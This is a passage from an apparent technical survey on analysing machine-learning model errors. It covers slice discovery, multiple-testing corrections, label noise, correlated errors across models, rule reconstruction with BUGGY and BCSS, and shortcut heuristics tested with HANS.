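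Some of the slices contained rare cases, some had many wrong labels, and the rest consisted of conflict cases, such as collapsed lungs without a drain when the model detects collapsed lungs by the drains doctors insert to treat them. On photograph slices of this last kind, Domino did worse than a simple method that sorts cases only by correct label and predicted label. Separating the false positives from the false negatives is therefore a good first step for someone who suspects a shortcut.

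People still have to interpret a slice, and they can misinterpret it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), users looked at groups of images and wrote down what they thought the model was failing on. They found the groups from slice discovery algorithms easier to describe than those from a naive baseline. But descriptions that fitted more images were not significantly more likely to be correct. For 75% of the groups, at least one of three users gave a different description from the others.

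A more recent method starts from a suspected cue and looks for where in the image the model uses it. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) train two helper models. The first learns the same task as the audited model, but from data in which the suspected cue, such as a patient's sex, is roughly unrelated to the answer. The second learns to predict the cue. The method then compares the heatmaps of all three models for each image. If the audited model's heatmap resembles the second helper's in ways that the first helper's doesn't explain, the method treats the matching regions as evidence of a shortcut. A similar comparison with the first helper gives the regions relevant to the task.

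The method then sorts the images into eight groups by where these regions lie, and an image can belong partly to several groups. It measures each group's error rate on half of the test images and uses those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, while a random fifth would contain 20%. In the best case, a person who inspected the riskiest 100 of 500 bird pictures would find about 40 errors, compared with 11 in a random 100. In the worst case, with skin lesions, they would find about 32 compared with 20.

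Achara and colleagues planted strong correlations in the training data themselves, and the method can be used only when the suspected cue is known in advance. The images it selected also varied between retrained copies of a model. Two copies shared between 26% and 53% of their selected images, compared with 20% for random selection.

### Searching many slices

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases overall, and a search finds a slice of 40 cases with 12 errors. If the slice were no harder than the rest, it would have four errors on average, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 0.0004, which seems to show that the slice is harder.

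It looks much weaker if the software examined 500 slices to find this one. If all 500 were the same size, independent and no harder than the rest, there would still be about a 17% chance that at least one contained 12 or more errors. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of slices searched, which gives 0.0001, and the slice fails this stricter test.

The remedy is to write down what defines the slice, collect 40 new cases that fit, and count the errors. This tests only one hypothesis, so the ordinary threshold applies, and eight errors would meet it (the chance of eight or more at a 10% error rate is about 0.04). If the slice's true error rate is 30%, the new sample has about a 94% chance of containing at least eight errors. The new sample also gives a fairer estimate of the error rate. The first estimate is probably too high, because the search picked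 the slice for having many errors.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares Bonferroni's correction with two less strict ones on census data. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it reports. The other, α-investing, tests slices in sequence and takes advantage of the search putting the most suspicious ones first. Overlap between slices complicates the testing because their results are then not independent.

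A low p-value (the probability of a result at least as bad by chance) also doesn't mean that a slice is especially bad. In a census data example from *FreaAI* (2021), the model was 68.8% accurate on a slice of 122 people and 79.7% accurate on a slice of 8,538. The larger slice had the much lower p-value because it contained so many more people. A developer looking for the worst failures should therefore rank slices by error rate after ruling out those that chance could explain.

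People who read errors by hand have the same problem. A reader who tries twenty ways of grouping their notes and keeps the most striking one has searched through twenty hypotheses, usually without counting them.

### Wrong labels

Error analysis usually relies on the labels being correct, which becomes riskier as models improve. If 1% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong and an independent 1% of the model's answers are wrong, half of the recorded errors are mistakes in the labels. If those mistakes are concentrated in one kind of case, they form a slice that looks like a weakness of the model.

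Beesetty found such a slice by checking where the inspector and the native speakers disagreed most. In the English version of a problem about the percentage of puppies with spots, a man's dogs each have 13 puppies "with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots, which changes the right answer from 89% to 11%. All twelve models scored zero on both versions of this problem in those two languages. Someone who hadn't seen the translations could mistake this for a failure to reason in Bengali. The inspector found Collapse in 27 of 32 such answers, while the two groups of native speakers found it in 4 and 8.

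Comparing the numbers in different translations found other faults, including a missing quantity that changed an answer from 40 to 500. This comparison could not catch the missing spots because every number in that problem was still there, so someone had to read the problem to notice the omission.

Checking labels requires judgement. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people examined 127 questions that models which process images and text had apparently got wrong. By majority vote, they blamed the label or an ambiguous question in 15.7% of cases. The study compares this with 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that people were more likely to blame the labels. That comparison is doubtful because the 2.6% seems to come from a different set of questions. The sample of 127 deliberately included extra questions that one of the models had flagged, and the agreement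 figures imply that GPT-5.4 blamed the label in at least five of them (3.9%).

People need to check the labels on a sample of the model's successes as well as on its errors. If they recheck only the errors, their corrections can only raise the model's score, because cases in which the model matched a wrong label still count as successes.

### Errors that models share

If several models fail on the same cases, they may have learned the same rule. But accurate models agree on most cases anyway, so a raw count of agreements says little. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa to pairs of models:

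κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, κ is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. In 1,000 cases, each model makes 100 errors, and both models are wrong on 70 of the same cases, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

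A low κ is evidence against a shared rule, because two models that apply the same rule to the same inputs make the same errors (unless their outputs are partly random). A high κ is harder to interpret. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, the strongest models reached a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 with human observers, higher than the average of 0.49 between pairs of people. The models tended to make errors on the same items as people, but they could have processed the images quite differently.

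Error consistency also does not account for which wrong answer each model gave. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each option, and according to Kim and colleagues, it too finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

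The random baseline is too low for inferring that models share a rule, though, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. If one wrong option attracted three quarters of all errors and the other two shared the rest equally, two models that otherwise answered independently would agree on 59% of the questions they both got wrong. The models would share a tendency to choose that option, but they could be choosing it for different reasons.

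Difficulty has a similar effect. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same questions in different languages and finds that shared wrong answers are concentrated on hard questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen models made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Similar training text, features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could each have caused this correlation. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possible mistakes, but removing those questions changed the average shared error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause.

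Different models' forecasting errors can also coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of that correlation could arise without any shared method. For example, two forecasters who say 50% for every event will have identical errors, however they reached that number.

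Changing the questions can separate some possible explanations for a pattern of errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked across 24 models for groups of questions where a model that missed one tended to miss the others, as might happen if the questions required the same knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters and not the questions. It also depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker pattern remained without it.

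## Reconstructing a rule from the errors it produces

A slice with a high error rate shows where a model fails. To infer the model's rule, someone has to propose a rule and check that it would produce the same wrong answers the model gave. This works best when there are many possible wrong answers. A classifier with two labels can be wrong in only one way on each input, so a single error fits every rule that fails on that input. When the answer is a number, many wrong answers are possible, so reproducing the model's exact error is stronger evidence for a rule.

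### Faulty subtraction

BUGGY, an early program for this purpose, diagnosed errors in schoolchildren's arithmetic. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain why a pupil makes a mistake as well as identify it. They treated the pupil's method as a correct procedure with one or more small faults, which they called bugs.

Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45. The right answer is 35, and at least two bugs lead to 45. The pupil may take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Or the pupil may borrow ten for the units, which gives 12 − 7 = 5, and then forget to reduce the next column, which again gives 5 − 1 = 4. Another problem separates them:

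| Procedure | 52 − 17 | 54 − 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 35 | 36 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 45 | 44 |
| Borrow without reducing the next column | 45 | 46 |

The two bugs give the same answer to 52 − 17 because the units digits differ by 5. If the upper digit is a and the lower digit b is larger, one bug produces b − a and the other produces 10 + a − b, which are equal only when b − a = 5. That holds for 5 of the 45 pairs of digits that require borrowing, so the bugs would have given different answers to most other problems with borrowing. A careless slip could also produce 45, but slips are unlikely to keep producing the same answers as one of the bugs.

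An earlier report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes real cases from addition. One pupil answered 1345 to 328 + 917, where the right answer is 1245. He correctly carried a 1 from the units to the tens, but then added the same 1 again in the hundreds. Readers can test this diagnosis by predicting the pupil's answers to two new sums in the report.

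Whenever a column added up to ten or more, another pupil wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. For 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. His teacher believed for much of a school year that his errors were random. He had set up this sum correctly from a word problem, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

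His multiplication had the same bug. For 8 × 6 he got 48 and wrote down the 4. This is good support for the diagnosis, because the bug was inferred from a different kind of problem. But he also got 17 + 8 right, which the bug doesn't predict. Brown and colleagues suggest that he did simple additions by another method, perhaps counting on his fingers. That may well be true, but it needs its own test, because any diagnosis can be made to fit the answers if enough exceptions are allowed.

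Brown and VanLehn report using BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, to analyse thousands of pupils and compile a large catalogue of subtraction bugs. The programs could explain a pupil's errors by combining bugs from the catalogue. Allowing combinations accounts for more pupils' errors but makes accidental matches more likely, because 100 bugs would form 4,950 pairs. The catalogue did not explain why pupils have these bugs and not others, so Brown and VanLehn developed a theory that predicts which bugs learners will show for a given skill.

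Many pupils fitted nothing in such catalogues. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, put the share of children whom subtraction programs could not diagnose at about half. (This is a different Burton.)

### Editing a correct program until it makes the mistake

People can list the plausible bugs in subtraction, but not in a task where every problem has its own rule. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, have a language model propose the faults instead. They apply this method, Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis (BCSS), to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

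BCSS starts from a reference program that solves the puzzle correctly. The program is written in short lines of a small programming language with 160 built-in operations, such as rotating a grid or finding the most common colour. A language model, Google's Gemini, receives this program, the puzzle and one person's wrong answer. It proposes replacements for a few lines that might make the program produce that answer. Ordinary software then makes the edits, removes any lines that no longer affect the result, and runs the new program. BCSS keeps the new program only if it reproduces the wrong answer. BCSS makes fifteen attempts for each error, with five attempts at each limit of two, four and eight edited lines.

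In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which turns red. People's most common wrong answer matches the output of a program that turns the rightmost shape red instead. That program is right on the first two of the three examples and wrong on the third, so someone who worked out a rule from the first two and didn't check it against the third could easily have settled on it. In shortcut terms, position was a cue and the third example was a conflict case.

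A language model can produce a convincing explanation for almost any answer, so it matters that the explanation here is a program that must reproduce the error when run. But the model has seen the answer it is explaining, so a match shows only that a nearby program can produce this error. BUGGY's diagnoses had to fit a pupil's answers to several problems, but BCSS usually has one wrong grid from one person for each puzzle, and the next puzzle has a different rule.

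### How many errors the method reproduces

The human errors come from a collection in which more than 1,700 people tried 800 ARC puzzles, with up to three attempts at each. LeGris and colleagues removed wrong answers that probably did not come from a wrong rule: blank grids, copies of a grid in the puzzle, and answers within two squares of the correct one. They also left out 31 puzzles for which they had no reference program. This left 7,402 wrong attempts on 723 puzzles. BCSS found at least one program for 3,636 of them (49.1%). A program's output could differ from the person's answer by up to two squares if the grid had ten or more squares. Counting only exact matches, the share was 42.7%.

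Trying every possible single-line change to the 400 human-written reference programs produced more than 16 million candidate programs, which together reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts on those puzzles. BCSS reproduced about twice as many with fifteen attempts per error. About half of the errors BCSS explains therefore seem to need changes to more than one line, and such changes produce too many possible programs to search exhaustively.

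LeGris and colleagues also tested two language models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. The table covers the 400 puzzles with human-written reference programs. "Extra shortening" is how much shorter the programs are than those from a control run. The last column gives the share of reproduced errors whose programs fit some but not all of the puzzle's examples.

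| Solver | Correct answers | Wrong answers reproduced, after filtering | Extra shortening (percentage points) | Fits some examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 33.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 14.7% |

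These shares were calculated after filtering, so they overstate the proportion of all errors that BCSS reproduced. At high effort, 411 of the 1,153 wrong responses from GPT-OSS-120B contained no usable grid, and BCSS reproduced only about 31% of the 1,153. It reproduced about 38% of all wrong attempts by people before filtering.

BCSS could have missed the rest for several reasons. It can replace lines but not add them, so it will tend to miss errors in which someone made the rule more elaborate. Other errors may need more edits than it allows, and some may follow no consistent rule. A failure to find a program is therefore weak evidence that the solver was guessing.

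Even so, it explains a larger share than earlier work would have suggested. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) found that errors by GPT-4 and by specialised puzzle-solving programs were harder to categorise than human errors. LeGris and colleagues think more capable models now make more systematic errors.

### Simpler rules than the right one

The programs that reproduce errors are shorter than the reference programs, which could mean that people and models use simpler rules. The method could also explain the difference, because BCSS replaces lines and deletes the ones that have become irrelevant, so its programs can get shorter but never longer.

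To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct grid as the target. On the puzzles with human-written reference programs, the resulting programs were 5.2% shorter than the references. The programs for people's wrong answers were 19.1% shorter, which gives the 13.9-point difference in the table. On the other puzzles, where a language model had also written the reference programs, the difference was 21.5 points.

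The control probably doesn't remove all of the bias. A reference program already produces the correct grid, so edits that target that grid don't have to change what the program does. Edits that target a wrong grid do, and replacing one line often makes the lines before it irrelevant. In one puzzle, the right program tries eight rotations and reflections to see which fits, and replacing that search with a fixed reflection makes fourteen lines useless. A stricter control would use plausible wrong grids that nobody had given as answers. If BCSS could reproduce half of those as well, with programs just as short, neither its coverage nor the shortening would be much evidence about people's rules.

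Comparisons between solvers are less vulnerable, because the same bias affects all of them. On the 56 puzzles where people and every model configuration made errors, the extra shortening for GPT-OSS-120B rose from 18.6 points at high effort to 29.3 at low effort. The same model seems to use simpler rules when it reasons less. The broader claim, that less accurate solvers use simpler rules, rests on only five groups. People are also an awkward case in the table, since they made far more errors than Qwen3.5-27B but showed about the same shortening. (An earlier version of Gemini proposed the programs for those human errors, which makes the comparison less exact.)

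The most common type of error was using the wrong feature in an otherwise correct operation, such as choosing the red shape by position instead of by rarity. LeGris and colleagues call this attribute misselection, and it accounted for 45.2% of the human errors that BCSS reproduced on the 400 puzzles. Leaving out part of the procedure accounted for 11.9%, and applying the wrong kind of transformation to the right objects accounted for 10.8%. Another 22.3% did not fit any category. Attribute misselection was also the most common type for the models on the 56 shared puzzles, ranging from 42.6% of errors for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 63.7% for Qwen3.5-27B.

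These similarities are broad, and people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. The programs also differed in detail. Between 10% and 16% of the models' errors involved an added arithmetic step, such as doubling a number, compared with about 5% of human errors. People more often skipped a single step of drawing or colouring.

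### Several programs for one error

For the human errors that BCSS could explain, the median number of different programs per unique wrong grid was two, and one grid had twelve. BCSS made only fifteen attempts at each error, so it may have missed other programs. Most of these errors therefore fit more than one rule, as 52 − 17 = 45 does. The programs may give different results on another grid, which would distinguish between them as 54 − 18 does between the subtraction rules.

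Two programs can explain a mistake differently but give the same result on every grid, so the person's answers can't show which explanation is right. For example, in a puzzle where isolated squares grow into three-by-three blocks of a new colour, a person might leave the centre of each block in its old colour. One program does this by recolouring only the background squares around the centre. Another draws the outline of the block and omits the step that fills it in.

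LeGris and colleagues measured how much this matters by planting 148 known errors in reference programs. When they allowed up to three edits, BCSS found some program for all but one of the resulting grids. But it recovered the exact program containing the planted error in only 62% to 65% of cases, although most of the errors involved a single line. A language model then sorted the programs into error types. The whole process, from planted error to final label, gave the right category 65% to 76% of the time, depending on the number of edits allowed. The 45.2% figure for attribute misselection is subject to the same uncertainty. Gemini models both proposed and labelled the programs, so a tendency in those models could affect both steps.

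The examples in each puzzle provide another check, since a rule that somebody worked out from them should usually fit at least one. For 77.4% of the human attempts that BCSS reproduced, the programs fitted none. Some of these people may have understood the rule but carried out only part of it. In other cases, BCSS may have found a program that produces the person's wrong answer through different reasoning. The rightmost-shape rule is among the 20.9% that fitted some of the examples and are therefore better supported. In the remaining 1.7%, the program fitted every example but gave a different answer from the official one. The examples were therefore consistent with more than one rule, and the "error" was arguably as good as the official answer.

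### Predicting errors from the training task

BUGGY and BCSS work backwards from a wrong answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started instead from the task language models are trained on, predicting the next word of internet text. They reasoned that a model trained this way would be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They also expected higher accuracy on common tasks than on rare ones, and on likely inputs than on unlikely ones.

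One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To decode the message, a solver shifts every letter back. The procedure is the same whether the result is an ordinary sentence or an improbable string of words, so the researchers varied how probable the correct output was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable. Other tasks showed differences in the same direction:

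| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in a shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

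The wrong answers are informative too. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it produced a different fluent sentence: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A solver that shifted letters and occasionally slipped would have produced misspelled words, and one that used the wrong shift throughout would have produced gibberish.

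One rule that would do this combines the evidence from the encoded letters with how likely each candidate sentence is. Suppose the letters favour the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times more common in ordinary text. A solver that multiplies these two ratios will rank the wrong sentence higher, by 5 to 1. The same rule helps when the correct sentence is the more common one.

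A careful person might also use plausibility to catch slips when decoding, so the difference in accuracy does not prove that next-word training is the cause. McCoy and colleagues derived this explanation before testing it, and it held across several tasks, which counts in its favour. However, it is much less specific than a program from BCSS, because it predicts which kinds of question GPT-4 will get wrong more often, but not that a particular message will be decoded as a sentence about the apocalypse.

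### Reasoning models

Models released after GPT-4 are also trained to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this type. Overall, o1-preview was much more accurate, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

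How common a task was had mostly stopped affecting accuracy. The tasks may have become too easy, since a model that gets nearly everything right has no room to do better on the common version. The researchers therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With less probable messages, it also decoded shifts of 13 more accurately than shifts of 12.

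The number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a model generates while reasoning is another measure of difficulty. o1-preview was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words, and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letters, which is a rarer task. But it used far more tokens on the second letters, a difference that error counts alone would not show. The cause is uncertain because OpenAI did not show users the reasoning. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may favour probable text as it writes out its reasoning, or may choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look. These results are for a model from 2024, and current models may differ.

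### Preferences when no answer is right

In a more recent study, *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) used ciphers to measure such preferences directly. They gave models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so any preference in the answers must come from the model.

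The method uses the probability that a model assigns to each of the 26 possible shifts, from 0 to 25. For prompt i, let yᵢ be the list of log-ratios that compare each of 25 shifts with one reference shift. Cheng and colleagues assume

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise,

where u is a preference that stays the same across prompts and δᵢ is the evidence in that prompt. With random strings, δᵢ is zero. The best estimate of u is then almost exactly the average of the yᵢ, pulled slightly towards zero by an assumption that extreme preferences are unlikely. Converting it back into probabilities gives the model's overall preference among the shifts.

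All three small models that Cheng and colleagues tested clearly preferred some shifts to others, and these preferences differed between models. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, which the researchers think may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, where the shift is three. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

They then asked questions about people without giving the information needed to answer them, so the correct response was "unknown". The usual bias score for this test combines how often a model guesses with how far its guesses lean towards a stereotype. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for questions about disability and religion. It rarely chose "unknown" on the disability questions, and often gave both stereotyped answers and answers that went against the stereotype. On religion it mostly chose "unknown", but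 its remaining answers leaned towards the stereotype. Anyone inferring the model's rule from the score alone would have confused these two behaviours.

The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and so far Cheng and colleagues have used it only where the prompt contains no evidence. They don't claim that the models store u or calculate with it. But a measured preference still predicts specific errors. If a model favours a shift of three when there is nothing to decode, it should also choose three too often when it misreads a real message.

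## Testing whether the model really uses that rule

A rule can predict a model's mistakes without being the rule that the model uses. When LeGris and colleagues planted known errors, their method often found a different program that gave the same wrong grid. Anyone who wants to go from a good match to a claim about the model's decision basis has to defend four premises:

1. The errors are systematic.
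2. The proposed rule predicts them.
3. Rival rules do not predict them equally well.
4. The pattern does not come from the way someone measured the errors.

If all four are true, the model probably uses the rule. The conclusion can't be stronger than that, because nobody can list every rival.

Ruling out rivals is usually the hardest part. Suppose the scanner that prints the marker at the first hospital also produces slightly darker images. A model that relies on darkness will then make almost the same errors as one that relies on the marker. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new errors on the odds between two hypotheses, A and B:

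odds after = odds before × (probability of the errors under A / probability of the errors under B)

The marker rule is wrong on every conflict case and the lesion rule on 10% of them, so each error on a conflict case multiplies the odds of the marker rule over the lesion rule by ten. But these errors are equally probable under the marker rule and the darkness rule, so any number of them would leave the odds between those two unchanged. Only images on which the two rules give different predictions would help, such as a dark image without the marker.

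### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built conflict cases on purpose for models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their test set, HANS, is also the source of the swapped sentences that separated the hundred copies of BERT. They suspected that models were using three shortcuts, which they called heuristics:

| Heuristic | The model answers "it follows" whenever | Example where that is wrong |
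| --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | Every word of the second sentence is in the first | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." "The doctors saw the manager." |
| Subsequence | The second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first | "The senator near the lawyer danced." "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | The second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." "The actor slept." |

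The training data gave reason to suspect these heuristics before any test was run. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used for training, 2,158 pairs fit the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. A model could label about half of the contradicting pairs correctly with another shortcut, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. The researchers tested BERT and three older models, each of which represents sentences differently.

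| Model | MNLI test | HANS, heuristics right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores word order (DA) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Reads words in sequence (ESIM) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Uses a grammatical tree (SPINN) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

### Objections to the argument

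Guessing would give about 50% in every HANS column, so errors like these are systematic. The cause could still be that the sentences are hard, since people misread some of them too. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested people on a sample of the pairs. Three linguists got 97% right and 95 crowd workers got 76%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it did not (77%), so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for models that almost always answer "it follows".

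A rule is also easy to fit to past errors, so it has to predict errors on new inputs, preferably in some detail. The heuristics predicted the overall pattern in BERT's errors but missed some of the detail. Every constituent is also a subsequence, so a model that always used the subsequence heuristic would fail equally on both kinds of pair. BERT did better on the constituent pairs. Among the lexical overlap cases, it got 39% right when the first sentence joined two nouns with "and", but 0% when subject and object were swapped. BERT's rule therefore resembled the heuristics but had exceptions that they do not describe.

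A model that answers "it follows" to everything would produce the same pattern on HANS as one that uses the heuristics. BERT's 84% on MNLI rules this out for BERT, because MNLI has three possible answers. Other models need the same check. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGLM3-6B, a small language model, with three worked examples in the prompt. It scored 100% where the heuristics were right and 0% where they were wrong, exactly as a model using them would. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary pairs with three equally common answers, so it was probably giving nearly the same answer every time.

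McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT was unable to tell who did what to whom, because earlier research had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT probably had this information but did not learn to use it for this task when trained on MNLI.

Faults in the test can also produce a pattern, as the mistranslated puppy problem did. MNLI has separate labels for sentences that contradict each other and sentences that are unrelated, while HANS has one label for both. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of either MNLI label as "does not follow", then checked other ways of combining the labels and got similar results. They also chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, to keep unfamiliar grammar from causing the failures.

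### Later models on the same test

Size alone may not remove the heuristics, though all the models discussed here are now old. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and the much larger GPT-3 did about equally well on HANS after training on MNLI. GPT-4 did far better than BERT without any such training. On the pairs where the heuristics mislead, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequence and 80% for constituent. Most of the weaker models they tested scored much lower. For example, LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%.

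A higher score on conflict cases doesn't always mean a model has stopped using a shortcut. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o each sentence together with a formal diagram of its meaning. The model's accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "does not follow" more often, which happened to be right on many HANS pairs. Conflict cases therefore need to be scored alongside cases where the cue and the intended rule agree.

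### Several rules at once

The argument so far assumes that the model uses one rule, but it may use several. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems that fit two rules equally well. Each problem had two numbers, and the answer was both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. For example, 3 and 7 gave 5. They then tested the model on pairs for which the rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model's answers matched the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7% of the time. These add up to 100%, so the model seems to have used one of the two rules on every problem, but not always the same one.

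Their medical test gave a mixed result too. The model chose among five diagnoses after reading a case description, and some descriptions included a suggested diagnosis that added no clinical evidence. In training, 70% of the suggestions were right. The researchers then tested the model on the same cases with and without a wrong suggestion. Its accuracy fell from 65.8% without the suggestion to 37.0% with it, a relative drop of about 44%. That result lies between the 0% expected from a model that always followed suggestions and the 65.8% expected from one that ignored them.

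That figure fits at least two explanations. The model could follow the suggestion on some cases and ignore it on others, or it could weigh the suggestion against the clinical evidence every time. Varying the strength of the evidence would help distinguish these explanations. If the model weighs the two, wrong suggestions should reduce its accuracy most when the evidence is weak.

A mixture of rules is still a decision basis, since the decision basis includes the way a model combines features. With a mixture, these tests can establish that the model uses the suggestion and how much accuracy it loses when the suggestion is wrong. But it would be false here to say that the model's rule is to follow the suggestion, even though that rule would predict many of the errors.

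### Editing one thing at a time

Conflict cases from a template or another hospital may differ from ordinary cases in several ways. A more precise test is to change only the suspected cue in an input and compare the outputs. If removing the marker from an X-ray changes the diagnosis, the image's darkness can't be the reason for the change.

It is difficult to change only one thing in a test input. Yuan and colleagues tested whether models treat negation as a sign of contradiction by adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence. These phrases are always true, so the correct answer stays the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. But it also fell to 67.4% when they added a phrase with no negation, such as "and red is red", five times. The two tests are not exactly comparable, but odd extra text clearly lowers accuracy even without negation, so the full 31-point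 drop should not be attributed to negation.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test. One language model proposes possible cues and writes a small program for each that checks whether a text contains it. The method uses statistical tests to select the cues that are associated with a label in the training data. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove a cue without changing the correct label, the program confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls far enough, the method counts the cue as used.

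BERT used nine of the ten cues found in MNLI, and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten. A strong correlation between a cue and a label in the training data therefore isn't enough to show that a model uses the cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing one pattern may change other properties of the text, and that GPT-4o removed cues together when they occurred together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue. In an audit of 100 edited texts, 94 kept the right answer. The method also found no cues that the model used when they applied it to reviews sorted by sentiment. They expected this, because words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment itself. However, an edit that has to preserve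 the sentiment may replace one positive word with another, in which case a model that only counted positive words would also show no change.

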